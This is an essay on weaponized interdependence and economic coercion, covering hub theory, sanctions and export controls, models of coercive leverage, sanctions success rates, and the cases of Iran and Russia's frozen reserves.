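# Weaponized interdependence and the weakness of norms against economic coercion

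## What is weaponized interdependence?

In April 2025 China began to require its companies to get a licence before exporting rare earth magnets, which car makers need for electric motors, sensors and power steering. Fortune's *How China's embrace of rare earth export controls is hitting the global car industry* (2025) reports that by early June European suppliers had shut several plants and production lines because they lacked magnets, and that Ford had stopped making one of its models in Chicago for a week.

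Political scientists use the term "weaponized interdependence" to mean a state's use of its control over central points in economic networks to gain information about other states or to pressure them. The United States does this mainly through banking, the dollar and advanced technology, and China has come to do it through minerals. The term dates from 2019, but the observation that trade gives some states power over others is much older.

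### From trade dependence to position in a network

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, whose main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its weaker neighbours in Central and Eastern Europe. The economist Barry Eichengreen recounts in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* that hardly anyone noticed it. Its central idea was the "influence effect", in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself, and can then extract concessions by threatening one. Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a state can use trade to build stockpiles and shift its purchases towards reliable partners, leaving outsiders with less to threaten. Eichengreen sees both effects today. President Trump has used tariffs and export controls to make other countries invest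 in the United States, and the targeted countries have started stockpiling and looking for other suppliers, much as Hirschman's framework would predict.

In *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of a book first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) turned this into a general theory. They use the term interdependence only where exchange has costly effects on both sides. A country that imports all its oil depends on trade in a way that a country importing perfume of the same value does not. Power comes from asymmetry, because the party that would lose less from a break in the relationship can use that fact in bargaining.

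How much a party would lose depends on how long it has to adjust, so Keohane and Nye separate sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is the harm an outside change does before a government has altered its policies. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the government has done what it can. Two countries might each import 35 percent of their petroleum and feel a price rise equally at first, but if one of them can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, only the other is vulnerable. The United States once bought about 85 percent of its bauxite abroad, but Keohane and Nye point out that its vulnerability can't be judged from that share without knowing the price of substitutes and the time needed to obtain them. Europe imports 98 percent of its rare earth magnets from China, and the closures of 2025 show that it is highly sensitive. How vulnerable it is depends on how much it would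 cost to build refineries and magnet plants elsewhere, and how many years that would take.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) looks at whole networks, whereas Hirschman, and for the most part Keohane and Nye, looked at pairs of states. It starts from the observation that as networks grow, a few points, called hubs, end up with far more connections than the rest. In economic life, a hub is a firm, system or place through which a large share of a network's traffic or supply must pass. The standard example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that carries payment instructions between banks, which some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used by 2016. Farrell and Newman argue that the important networks have become more concentrated around a few centres, most of them in rich countries and above all in the United States. Keohane and Nye had accepted that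 the United States looked like a hub, but they expected other hubs to matter too and the imbalances to shrink with time.

The addition explains cases that a balance of trade between two states cannot. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, it had almost no trade of its own with Iran left to cut. The sanctions still had force because of America's position between Iran and the rest of the world. Many of the penalties fell on companies in other countries, and those companies could not do without the American financial system.

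Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. The panopticon effect is the advantage a state gains from seeing what passes through a hub under its jurisdiction. They take the name from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers at the centre could watch everyone else. Before the First World War, for example, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, so its military planners could see where strategic goods were going. The chokepoint effect is the ability to deny others use of a hub or penalise them for using it. One rule can produce both effects, as China's licensing system did when it held back magnets and, according to the European suppliers' association, required some applicants to disclose information that touched on their intellectual property.

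A state needs legal or physical authority over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that can give the hub orders, so territory alone is not enough. In 2019 the American government could oblige internet companies to hand over data, but in Farrell and Newman's account it had no domestic institutions for making them cut another country off, so it had the panopticon effect there without the chokepoint effect. "It's not just about having a big market," Newman said in The Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020), giving China and Japan as examples of large economies with little hold over global networks. Farrell added that China's usual tool was the older one of restricting access to its own market. Their assessment of China is now out of date.

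The network theory does not fit magnets perfectly. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodity markets with many sellers, where a buyer who loses one supplier finds another. Their theory still covers rare earths because China accounts for 92 percent of refined output, so most of the world's supply must pass through Chinese refineries. But one could predict much of what happened in 2025 by asking, as Keohane and Nye do, who has an alternative and what it costs. The network theory adds to their account mostly in finance and technology, where a state can reach transactions that involve none of its own citizens.

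### Sanctions and export controls

Governments use this position to apply pressure through a few legal instruments. A sanction, in the broad sense, is a restriction that a government places on dealings with a foreign state, company or person to deter or change conduct it objects to. It may freeze assets, forbid transactions, cut off access to the banking system, refuse visas or stop aid. Collins-Chase (2023), in *Sanctions Primer*, a guide for members of the US Congress, notes that no single American statute defines the term and that analysts disagree about whether it includes export controls.

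Primary sanctions cover transactions linked to the state that imposes them through its citizens, companies or banks. Secondary sanctions penalize third-country firms for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when the deal has no such link and is legal in both partners' countries. According to the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, a foreign company may do business with the United States or with the target, but not with both (CNAS 2021). Congress first required such penalties over Iran in 1996, against foreign firms that helped develop its oil. Secondary sanctions annoy allies more than any other instrument. When the United States reimposed them in 2018, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that it was not the "economic policeman of the planet". They can also deter lawful business, since a bank that fears a penalty may refuse to handle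 even payments for medicine, a response that lawyers and aid agencies call overcompliance.

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before supplying goods, software or technology to foreign users. Most such controls concern dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. American rules can also cover products that a foreign company makes abroad with American technology or software, so export controls, too, can bind people outside the country that imposes them. Licensing also lets officials tighten or loosen a control without announcing it, by processing applications more slowly or more quickly. Three months after China's magnet rule took effect, *China's rare earths are flowing again, but not freely* reported that there was still huge uncertainty about how Beijing intended to enforce the system.

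### Coercion, denial and punishment

People often call all of this coercion, but governments impose economic losses for different reasons, and the reason determines what would count as success.

Economic coercion means threatening or imposing economic loss to make another state change what it does. The coercing state makes a demand, stated or understood, and implicitly promises to end the loss if the target complies. For example, President Carter's administration imposed the first American sanctions on revolutionary Iran in 1979 to press for the release of the embassy staff whom Iran was holding hostage. Iran knew what the United States wanted and was able to do it.

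Denial means withholding goods or technology to keep another state weaker, whether or not anything is demanded of it. The American controls on selling advanced computer chips to China, introduced in 2022, are mainly a form of denial. They set no conditions that China could meet to have them lifted, because their purpose was to slow its progress in military technology and artificial intelligence. Denial fails if the rival learns to make the goods itself. Eichengreen warns of this outcome, since the controls give China a reason to speed up its own investment.

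Punishment imposes a loss on a target for something it has already done. After the Iranian government violently put down the protests that followed the 2009 election, Congress authorized sanctions on the officials responsible. Those officials could not undo the crackdown. Punishment may still discourage them or others from similar acts later, and to that extent it overlaps with coercion.

A single measure can serve all these purposes, and Iran is again the clearest example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2025), American sanctions are meant to "deter, constrain, and encourage change" in Iran's behaviour. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump ordered a campaign to deny the Iranian government revenue. Two months later, American officials were negotiating indirectly with Iran over what it might do in exchange for sanctions relief. Throughout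 the year, the American government also kept penalising people for human rights abuses.

This mixture of coercion and denial makes sanctions hard to judge. The stated goal of the "maximum pressure" campaign in Trump's first term was to bring Iran to negotiate a wider agreement. Iran did not do so, and since 2019 it has exceeded the old agreement's limits on its nuclear activities, so the campaign failed as coercion. Officials nevertheless called it effective, pointing to Iran's worsening economy and to the money its government no longer had for missiles and allied militias. That may be a fair defence of the campaign as denial, but it does not show that the campaign worked as coercion.

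Mixed aims can also undermine one another. A government will yield to coercion only if it believes that the pressure will then stop. If it suspects that its opponent wants it poor and weak regardless, it has little reason to concede. American law adds to the difficulty in Iran's case, because the president must certify before lifting or waiving sanctions that Iran has met conditions that include ending both its support for terrorism and its proliferation activities. An Iranian negotiator who offers only limits on nuclear work has reason to wonder how much sanctions relief would follow.

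### An instrument in routine use

A norm is a shared expectation about what states should or should not do. A norm can survive being broken as long as other states treat the act as a violation. A taboo is a norm so strong that leaders largely rule out the forbidden act before weighing its advantages and disadvantages.

Norms are easier to keep when there is a bright line that everyone can see has been crossed. Exploding a nuclear weapon in war crosses such a line, but no comparable line separates trade policy from economic coercion. China, for example, introduced a licence for magnet exports instead of announcing a ban. It defended the licence as "common international practice" and, by the European suppliers' count, approved about a quarter of applications in the first two months. An outsider could interpret that as an attack, a bargaining move or an administrative delay.

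Even when people agree on the facts, whether an act harms someone or merely withholds a benefit depends on the baseline they compare it with. China harmed the car makers if the baseline is the previous year's trade, but it only declined to sell if the baseline is the principle that no country owes another its minerals.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars credit this partly to a taboo. Governments, however, use economic weapons routinely, and their use has grown. The US Treasury's main sanctions list grew from 912 people and organisations at the end of 2000 to 9,421 by October 2021. The puzzle is why no taboo of similar strength restrains economic coercion.

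Economic pressure does less immediate damage than military force can, since no sanction destroys a city in an afternoon. This helps explain why norms against economic coercion are weaker, but only in part, because economic pressure can also be dangerous. Keohane and Nye recall that the American embargo of 1940–41 exploited Japan's economic vulnerability and that Japan countered by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. They also expected states to exploit economic vulnerability chiefly where "normative constraints are low" and governments do not regard international rules as binding. The growth of the Treasury's sanctions list fits that expectation but does not explain why the constraints are low.

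States do sometimes hold back. In late 2025 China and the United States stepped away from their trade war and agreed what Eichengreen calls a tactical truce. Eichengreen finds the parallel with nuclear deterrence alarming, and it seems to hold better for the risk of escalation than for the scale of destruction. Farrell had suggested something similar in 2020, an implicit détente in which each side recognises that both are vulnerable and avoids doing the other fundamental harm. Because this restraint depends on fear of retaliation, it does not protect countries that cannot retaliate, whereas a taboo would.

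## How does control of a hub become power over other states?

The banks and companies that built the hubs of the world economy mostly wanted to save money or win customers. Governments discovered only later how much power these hubs could give them. In the early 1970s banks sent payment instructions abroad by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, developed its own messaging system and hoped to profit from other banks' use of it. Farrell and Newman recount that its competitors in Europe and America worried about depending on a rival, so in 1973 a group of them founded a cooperative called SWIFT, the network that later shut out Iran's banks. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the contest between New York and London.

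### Why networks concentrate

About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, a small fraction of the number using it by 2016. Farrell and Newman explain this kind of growth partly by network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join. A bank gains little from a messaging system that few other banks use.

Network growth also favours firms that are already well connected. In simple models, each newcomer is somewhat more likely to connect to a firm that already has many links. If the odds are proportional to the number of links, a bank with 20 is twice as likely as a bank with 10 to get the next one, and small early leads compound until a few banks hold most of the links. Central firms also see more of what is going on, which gives others another reason to connect to them.

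Once a hub exists, even a better competitor has to persuade many users to switch at about the same time, because a single bank that left SWIFT would lose its connection to the banks that stayed. Regulation can deepen users' dependence on the hub. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission ruled in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network. More institutions then joined and came to rely on it.

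The longer a central state leaves a network alone, the safer the network also looks to join. Drezner (2020), in his introduction to *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, which he edited with Farrell and Newman, points out that the United States stood at the centre of world finance long before it made much use of financial sanctions. Treasury officials at first resisted them as counterproductive. Private ownership also makes a network look safer, since foreign governments are more wary of one that another state runs.

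### When a government can use a hub

A hub can refuse a government that lacks either jurisdiction over it or domestic institutions that can give it orders, as SWIFT did in the 1990s. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company, and told the investigators to ask the banks. It continued to resist governments for the rest of the decade.

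After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could issue binding subpoenas for SWIFT's data. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, within reach of American law, and it complied. The Treasury searched the records in secret for several years to trace terrorist financing. When the programme became public, some European politicians objected on civil liberties grounds, but the EU accepted it as long as the United States shared what it found.

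Cutting a country off was harder because SWIFT was based in Belgium. In January 2012 an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran to finance its nuclear programme. The Senate Banking Committee adopted language in February that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT, and in March the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Farrell and Newman doubt that the United States or the EU could easily have done this alone. SWIFT was mainly under European law, which limited what the United States could do by itself. The EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act only when its member states agreed.

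The events of 2018 fit this account less well. The EU opposed cutting Iran off again, but SWIFT disconnected major Iranian institutions under the threat of American sanctions, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. If a state strictly needed jurisdiction over a hub, European opposition should have prevented the disconnection. A state seems able to make up for weak authority over one hub with strong authority over another, in this case the dollar system that SWIFT's member banks depended on.

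The internet is similarly concentrated. About 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of the traffic between continents, and when a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt in 2008, much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia stopped working. A large part of the world's data passes through the servers of a few American companies. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called this "a home game for us." The agency obtained records from those companies and copied traffic in bulk from the telephone firms that run the main lines.

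American officials rarely used the same position to cut anyone off. In the 1990s the Clinton administration let internet companies largely regulate themselves, which left later administrations few legal means of directing them. Those administrations also had little desire to, because they thought an open internet spread democracy and helped American business. During the 2009 protests in Iran, an American official asked Twitter to postpone a technical shutdown so that protesters could keep using it. The request was controversial, and officials did not publicly repeat it.

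It is hard to tell how much a lack of institutions mattered here and how much a lack of desire did. The United States built new surveillance programmes quickly once it wanted them, and informal pressure could sometimes replace legal authority. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster, 2021), a review of Drezner's volume, cites Natasha Tusikov's chapter on WikiLeaks. Under American pressure, payment firms stopped handling the organisation's funds, it lost its web address, and Amazon disabled its cloud storage.

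### Reaching companies abroad

The United States has two main legal devices for turning authority over its own hubs into authority over foreign companies. One is secondary sanctions, which work mostly through banks. A dollar payment between two foreign companies usually passes through the United States, where their banks hold correspondent accounts with American banks. Since 2010, American law has allowed the Treasury to bar a foreign bank from holding such an account if it does significant business with blacklisted Iranian banks.

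Suppose a bank in Frankfurt earns €100 million a year from business that requires dollars and €2 million from Iranian customers. It will drop the Iranian customers if it thinks keeping them creates more than a 2 percent chance of losing the dollar business. The US Treasury can therefore change the behaviour of many banks while punishing very few. The threat has little force against a bank with no dollar business. In 2012 the Treasury cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, from the US financial system, but the bank kept handling payments for Iranian oil.

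Governments may find it easier to pressure companies than the states where those companies are based. One reason, according to Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, is that a private firm gives less weight than its government would to how its compliance affects the wider economy. Europe's experience after 2018 is consistent with this. The EU set up a special payment channel to preserve trade with Iran, but as Stuster notes, many European companies left Iran anyway. Drezner counts this as a case of secondary sanctions succeeding against American allies.

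The other device is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts.

Its best-known target is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department required suppliers to get a licence before sending Huawei American goods. This did not cover many of the processors Huawei designed itself, because the Taiwanese company TSMC made them with too little American content for the controls to apply. In May 2020 the department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software. In August it extended the rule again to chips that other companies had designed. TSMC could not make advanced chips without American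 equipment, so that September it stopped shipping to Huawei, one of its largest customers.

Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Part of the fall came from the loss of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, which Huawei sold because it could no longer get the parts. But in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor from a Chinese factory, and in 2024 its revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan. Other Chinese companies also adapted. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) used language models to analyse what companies told investors, and found that Chinese firms had responded to American semiconductor controls by doing more research and development at home.

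Diplomacy against Huawei was less effective. American officials could forbid TSMC to sell to the company, but they could only urge foreign phone operators not to buy from it. The Trump administration threatened to reduce intelligence sharing with allies that let Huawei into their 5G networks. Drezner judged the outcome mixed in 2020, partly because Huawei's equipment was already deeply embedded in those networks.

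### What a cut-off costs

Both devices increase the share of a supply that one government can withhold. American companies may produce only part of what a target buys, but if producers elsewhere must also follow American orders, the target can lose most of its suppliers at once. The harm depends on how easily the target can replace them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is 3, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's price relative to another's leads buyers to shift the ratio of their purchases by about 3 percent. A high σ means that the suppliers are easy to swap. In the standard model, a price index P measures the cost of getting a given amount of usefulness from the best available mix of suppliers. P raised to the power 1 − σ is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each supplier's part of that sum equals its share of the buyer's spending. If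 suppliers with a combined share s disappear, a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. The price index therefore rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)).

The effect on total costs depends on the input's share of the buyer's budget. If the input makes up 5 percent of costs and demand is Cobb-Douglas, meaning the buyer always spends the same fraction of its budget on each input, total costs are multiplied by the price factor raised to the power 0.05. The results for σ = 3 are below.

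| Share of supply lost | Price index multiplies by | Total costs rise by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.7% |
| 85% | 2.58 | 4.9% |
| 90% | 3.16 | 5.9% |
| 95% | 4.47 | 7.8% |
| 99% | 10.00 | 12.2% |

A state that can withhold half the supply raises the target's costs by 1.7 percent. If it already controls 90 percent and gains another 5 points, it adds 1.9 percentage points to the damage, slightly more than the first 50 points added. This is because the damage depends on the share left in other hands. Each time that share halves, whether from 100 percent to 50 or from 10 to 5, the target's costs rise by about another 1.7 percent.

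Even the largest of these figures looks small compared with the plant closures that followed China's magnet controls in 2025. The formula assumes that the buyer has had time to reorganise its production and that the remaining suppliers can expand without limit at the same price. Neither is true in the first weeks of a cut-off. A car maker with no magnets in stock cannot use more steel instead. If a part accounts for 5 percent of a car's cost and nothing can replace it, a manufacturer that loses 90 percent of its supply of that part may lose up to 90 percent of its output. For the same loss of supply, the formula gives a cost increase of 5.9 percent.

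Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of supply chains, argues that when an input is a small part of a product's cost, a higher price hardly matters to the buyer, so the threat lies in losing the input altogether. Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat on natural disasters, which found that an affected supplier's customers suffered most when its product was specialised and hard to replace. A state that controls a cheap but hard-to-replace part can therefore do great harm, but the harm shrinks as buyers find substitutes or redesign their products.

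### A measure of power

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, define a dominant state's power as the most it could demand before the target would rather refuse. This limit is the target's loss from being cut off. The loss is the difference between the target's position with access, before any demands are made, and its position after it loses access and makes the best of what remains. If a government would lose $5 billion from a cut-off, it should accept a demand that costs it $4 billion and reject one that costs $6 billion.

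For a threat to withhold goods, they calculate the gap as

β × 1/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω)).

Here Ω is the share of the target's total spending that goes to the threatened goods, and β describes how much output grows when a producer increases all its inputs together. Apart from β, this is the logarithm of the price factor in the worked example, with Ω in place of s. Secondary sanctions raise Ω because they add goods from other countries to those the dominant state can withhold.

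Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use 2019 data to estimate a more detailed version of this measure for countries worldwide. They count the loss in producers' profits, which fall by a larger percentage than costs rise. At their value of β, 0.8, a 5.9 percent increase in costs reduces profits by about a fifth. The same loss is a much smaller fraction of national income, because profits are only part of that income.

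The study finds that finance is an important source of American power, while nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing. In many countries, the United States and its allies provide more than 80 or 90 percent of imported financial services, which are hard to replace. The study sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can switch suppliers, at 1.78 for finance and 6 for goods. With those values, losing 90 percent of foreign supply multiplies the price index of foreign goods by 1.6 and that of foreign financial services by 19.

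The second of these numbers depends heavily on an elasticity that economists can estimate only roughly. The study also groups goods into broad categories, which Clayton and colleagues acknowledge may hide China's hold on particular minerals. Its 2019 figures are therefore weak evidence about the power China showed over magnets six years later. They also describe the medium run, after producers have adjusted, and so leave out the earlier period when factories close.

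In their article for a general audience, Clayton and colleagues conclude from the curve that a target depending on a dominant state for 95 percent of an input must accept almost any terms, while at 85 percent the state's leverage "dissipates rapidly". The basic formula supports a weaker conclusion. Measured in logarithms, a fall from 95 to 85 percent removes about 37 percent of the target's loss, whatever the value of σ, and a fall from 99 to 90 percent removes half of it. Building even a small alternative would therefore help the target considerably. It could refuse the most burdensome demands, but the dominant state could still impose less burdensome ones.

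Their main example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after it annexed Crimea in 2014. They think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. It can only be part of the explanation, because Russia also kept selling oil and gas to China and India, as Clayton and colleagues observe in the earlier paper.

Unlike Farrell and Newman's approach, this one treats a hub as important only to the extent that the target has no good alternative to it, which is close to Keohane and Nye's idea of vulnerability. A state can also have power without a hub, by threatening several relationships together. In Clayton and colleagues' account, China does this when it combines loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods under its Belt and Road programme, so that a borrower who defaults risks losing them all. The measure leaves out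 the panopticon effect, however. A government may learn a great deal from another country's payment records, but the formula counts only what a government can withhold.

### How general is the theory?

Farrell and Newman described their two case studies as a "plausibility probe", meaning a check on whether a theory deserves further testing. They had good reason to choose finance and the internet, which many people regarded as decentralised networks. But the United States dominates both, so the cases cannot show how common it is for one state to dominate a network, or how other states would use that position.

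The 2021 volume looked at more industries and found the theory less useful in some of them. Emily Meierding argues that the United States would have difficulty weaponizing energy markets, although its role in shipping and dollar payments protects it from coercion. Mikhail Krutikhin concluded that European diversification and the greed of Russian oligarchs had undermined Russia's attempt to gain power through its gas pipelines. Drezner links the low rate of success in energy and transport to the more visible part governments play in those networks, which makes other countries warier of joining them.

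Stuster describes a further case, which suggests that a state may not need a central hub to coerce others. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme that builds the F-35 fighter, although Turkish factories made some of the parts and replacing them was likely to cost more than $1.5 billion. Florian Bodamer and Kaija Schilde use this case to argue that states can exploit even fairly balanced networks if they are willing to pay for it. If they are right, concentration mainly makes coercion cheaper for the state that uses it, and the theory describes only the most concentrated of the networks that states can exploit.

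As the term has become popular, people have used it more loosely. Drezner complains that, going by public commentary, "anything and everything has been weaponized", and that analysts use the word to attract attention or exaggerate a threat. One chapter of the book applies the theory to human rights norms, and Farrell and Newman say in their conclusion that they are uneasy about some of these extensions. The distinction between ordinary dependence and dependence on a network matters because a buyer who relies on one supplier may find another, while a country that wants to leave a dominant network has to find other users to leave with it.

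The critics also disagree about how long such power lasts. The historian Harold James argues that a dominant state that uses its hubs too often drives others to build alternatives. "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse," he writes. Stuster replies that rising powers would build alternatives anyway, because they could be cut off at any time. Both mechanisms probably operate, and the evidence in the book is not enough to separate their effects. A dominant state would preserve its position by binding itself to restraint only if James is largely right.

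Bruce Jentleson raises a more basic doubt, which Drezner largely shares, that Farrell and Newman measure power but give too little attention to whether it gets results. Older research had found that sanctions work better when other countries cooperate and no rival power steps in to support the target. Control of a hub makes both conditions less important and lowers the cost to the state applying the pressure, so governments are likely to try coercion more often. But the target still decides whether to give in, and it has less reason to do so if it expects further conflict with the same opponent. When Drezner wrote in 2020, the Trump administration's financial sanctions had produced no concessions from Iran or Venezuela.

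## What has economic coercion achieved, and at what cost to civilians?

Sanctions have achieved at least part of their purpose about a third of the time, according to the best-known attempt to count. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, starting with the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War. They divided some cases that had several targets, goals or phases, which gave 204 episodes, and judged 70 of them successful.

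They scored every episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A product of 9 or more counted as a success. If a government got everything it wanted but sanctions played only a small part, the episode scored 4 × 2 = 8 and counted as a failure. But 3 × 3 was just enough, so some of the 70 successes are cases in which sanctions contributed modestly to a partial result.

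The success rate varies with what the sanctioning government wanted:

| Goal | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratization | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military potential | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
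| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Sanctions also succeeded more often against friendly countries: 46 percent of the time when earlier relations had been cordial, compared with 19 percent when they had been hostile. Seven of the nine successes against hostile countries also involved military force or the threat of it. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national product, and failed ones 1.6 percent, excluding Iraq, which lost far more than any other target. The American campaigns against Iran and Russia made large demands of hostile countries, and sanctions have a poor record in such cases.

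Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the same study and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force. He found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession, did not regard six as economic sanctions, and thought three were impossible to judge.

Much of this dispute is about sanctions that accompany military force. If Pape were right only about those 18 cases, 22 successes would remain, or 19 percent. Pape asked whether sanctions can succeed alone, since their supporters present them as an alternative to war, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had contributed to success. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, replied to Pape in the same journal, and he maintained his view in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.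 The two sides' practical conclusions differ less than their numbers do, because Hufbauer and colleagues also warn governments not to rely on sanctions alone.

Governments are using sanctions more and more. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr et al., 2025) lists 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan et al., 2024) uses the same data to show that about 600 sanctions programmes were active in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier, and that the United States accounts for almost half of the cases in most years. Complete trade bans have nearly disappeared. They affected 3 percent of country pairs in the early 1990s and have affected less than 0.1 percent since 2003.

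Sanctions look somewhat more successful in this database. The New York Times (2022) reported that they had at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals, and completely achieved about 35 percent. One likely reason for the higher figure is that the database takes outcomes from public documents and sanctioning governments' announcements, and does not separately rate how much the sanctions contributed. A government that wants to drop an old sanction has reason to announce that it worked. The database also leaves out unofficial boycotts, which China often uses, so it is a better guide to Western practice than to Chinese practice.

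### Threats that worked

These counts mainly cover sanctions that took effect, so they miss many threats that succeeded without sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues include some threats, such as the one against Ecuador after its coup in 2000, but the database that Yalcin and colleagues describe includes none. A government that would rather concede than endure sanctions should concede before they begin. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) argued that most successful coercion should therefore end at the threat stage.

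Suppose a powerful state threatens 100 governments with sanctions. Forty give in at once. The other 60, mostly governments that have already decided they can endure sanctions, refuse. The state imposes sanctions on all 60, and 15 eventually yield. A researcher who studies only the sanctions imposed will count 15 successes out of 60, or 25 percent, although the state got its way in 55 of the 100 disputes.

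Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets changed their policies in over half the cases in a later dataset, which recorded threats as well as sanctions. They add that implicit threats may work even better, since any government considering testing a nuclear weapon or invading a neighbour can expect sanctions. On this view, even a failed sanction can be worth imposing because it makes the next threat believable.

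That defence is hard to test, because nobody can count the invasions that governments decided against for fear of sanctions. The figure of over half doesn't refute Pape either, because the dataset includes trade disputes. He excludes those because he wants to know whether economic pressure can achieve political goals, and a country may well change a tariff under pressure when it would not give up territory.

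Threats may also be becoming less effective. Since the 1990s, large countries have become more likely to impose sanctions on much smaller ones, a pattern not seen before the 1970s. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that small countries used to give in to the threat and now have more places to take their business. Control of a hub should make threats more effective, since it lets a state disrupt the target's business in third countries. The three cases below show both tendencies.

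### Iran, 2012 and 2018

The United States used its position in world finance against Iran twice within a decade. Both campaigns badly damaged Iran's economy, but only the first produced an agreement.

In 2012 the United States began to penalize foreign banks that did business with Iran's central bank, but exempted countries that were cutting their purchases of Iranian oil. The European Union stopped buying the oil that July, a few months after ordering SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from sanctions, and an interim deal followed in November. Under the full agreement of July 2015, Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich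 uranium.

This is about as good a result as sanctions have had against a hostile government with a great deal at stake. But the United States, which had earlier wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, in the end accepted a small, closely inspected programme, so sanctions brought Iran to a compromise that it had some reason to want.

President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed the American sanctions by November. Iran's oil exports fell again, to under 500,000 barrels a day at their lowest. The United States also demanded more than before, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment and to Iran's support for armed groups across the Middle East. Iran met none of the main ones. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and in June 2025 Israel and the United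 States bombed its nuclear sites.

The second campaign damaged Iran's economy at least as much as the first, so the amount of economic damage can't explain the different outcome. European governments joined the 2012 campaign but opposed the 2018 one, even though their companies complied with it. In 2018 the United States was also demanding much more, and it had just left an agreement whose main benefit to Iran was sanctions relief. A single comparison can't separate these causes. But they all concern what Iran would have had to give up and what it could expect in return, and control of a hub does not improve either.

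Iran has its own chokepoint in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for the Persian Gulf's oil. It closed the strait in 2026 and set off a crisis, but Kritik Bakış's *The New Age of Supply Chain Warfare* (2026) describes that crisis as a smaller danger to the American economy than China's hold over supply chains.

### The freeze of Russia's reserves

Western governments threatened Russia with severe sanctions before it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The threat failed to prevent the invasion, and within four days the United States, the European Union and their allies had blocked the Russian central bank from using the reserves it kept with them. These were worth about $300 billion, nearly half of its total. Central banks hold reserves to pay for imports and support their currencies in an emergency. Much of the money was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and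 governments around the world and is therefore itself a hub.

The rouble lost more than a third of its value in about two weeks. The central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent and restricted the movement of money abroad, and by April the rouble was back at its pre-war level. Russia could not use the frozen reserves, but it still had income from abroad. Energy prices were high and imports had collapsed, so in 2022 Russia earned about $230 billion more from abroad than it spent there, roughly three quarters of the frozen sum. In April the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year, but it shrank by little more than 1 percent.

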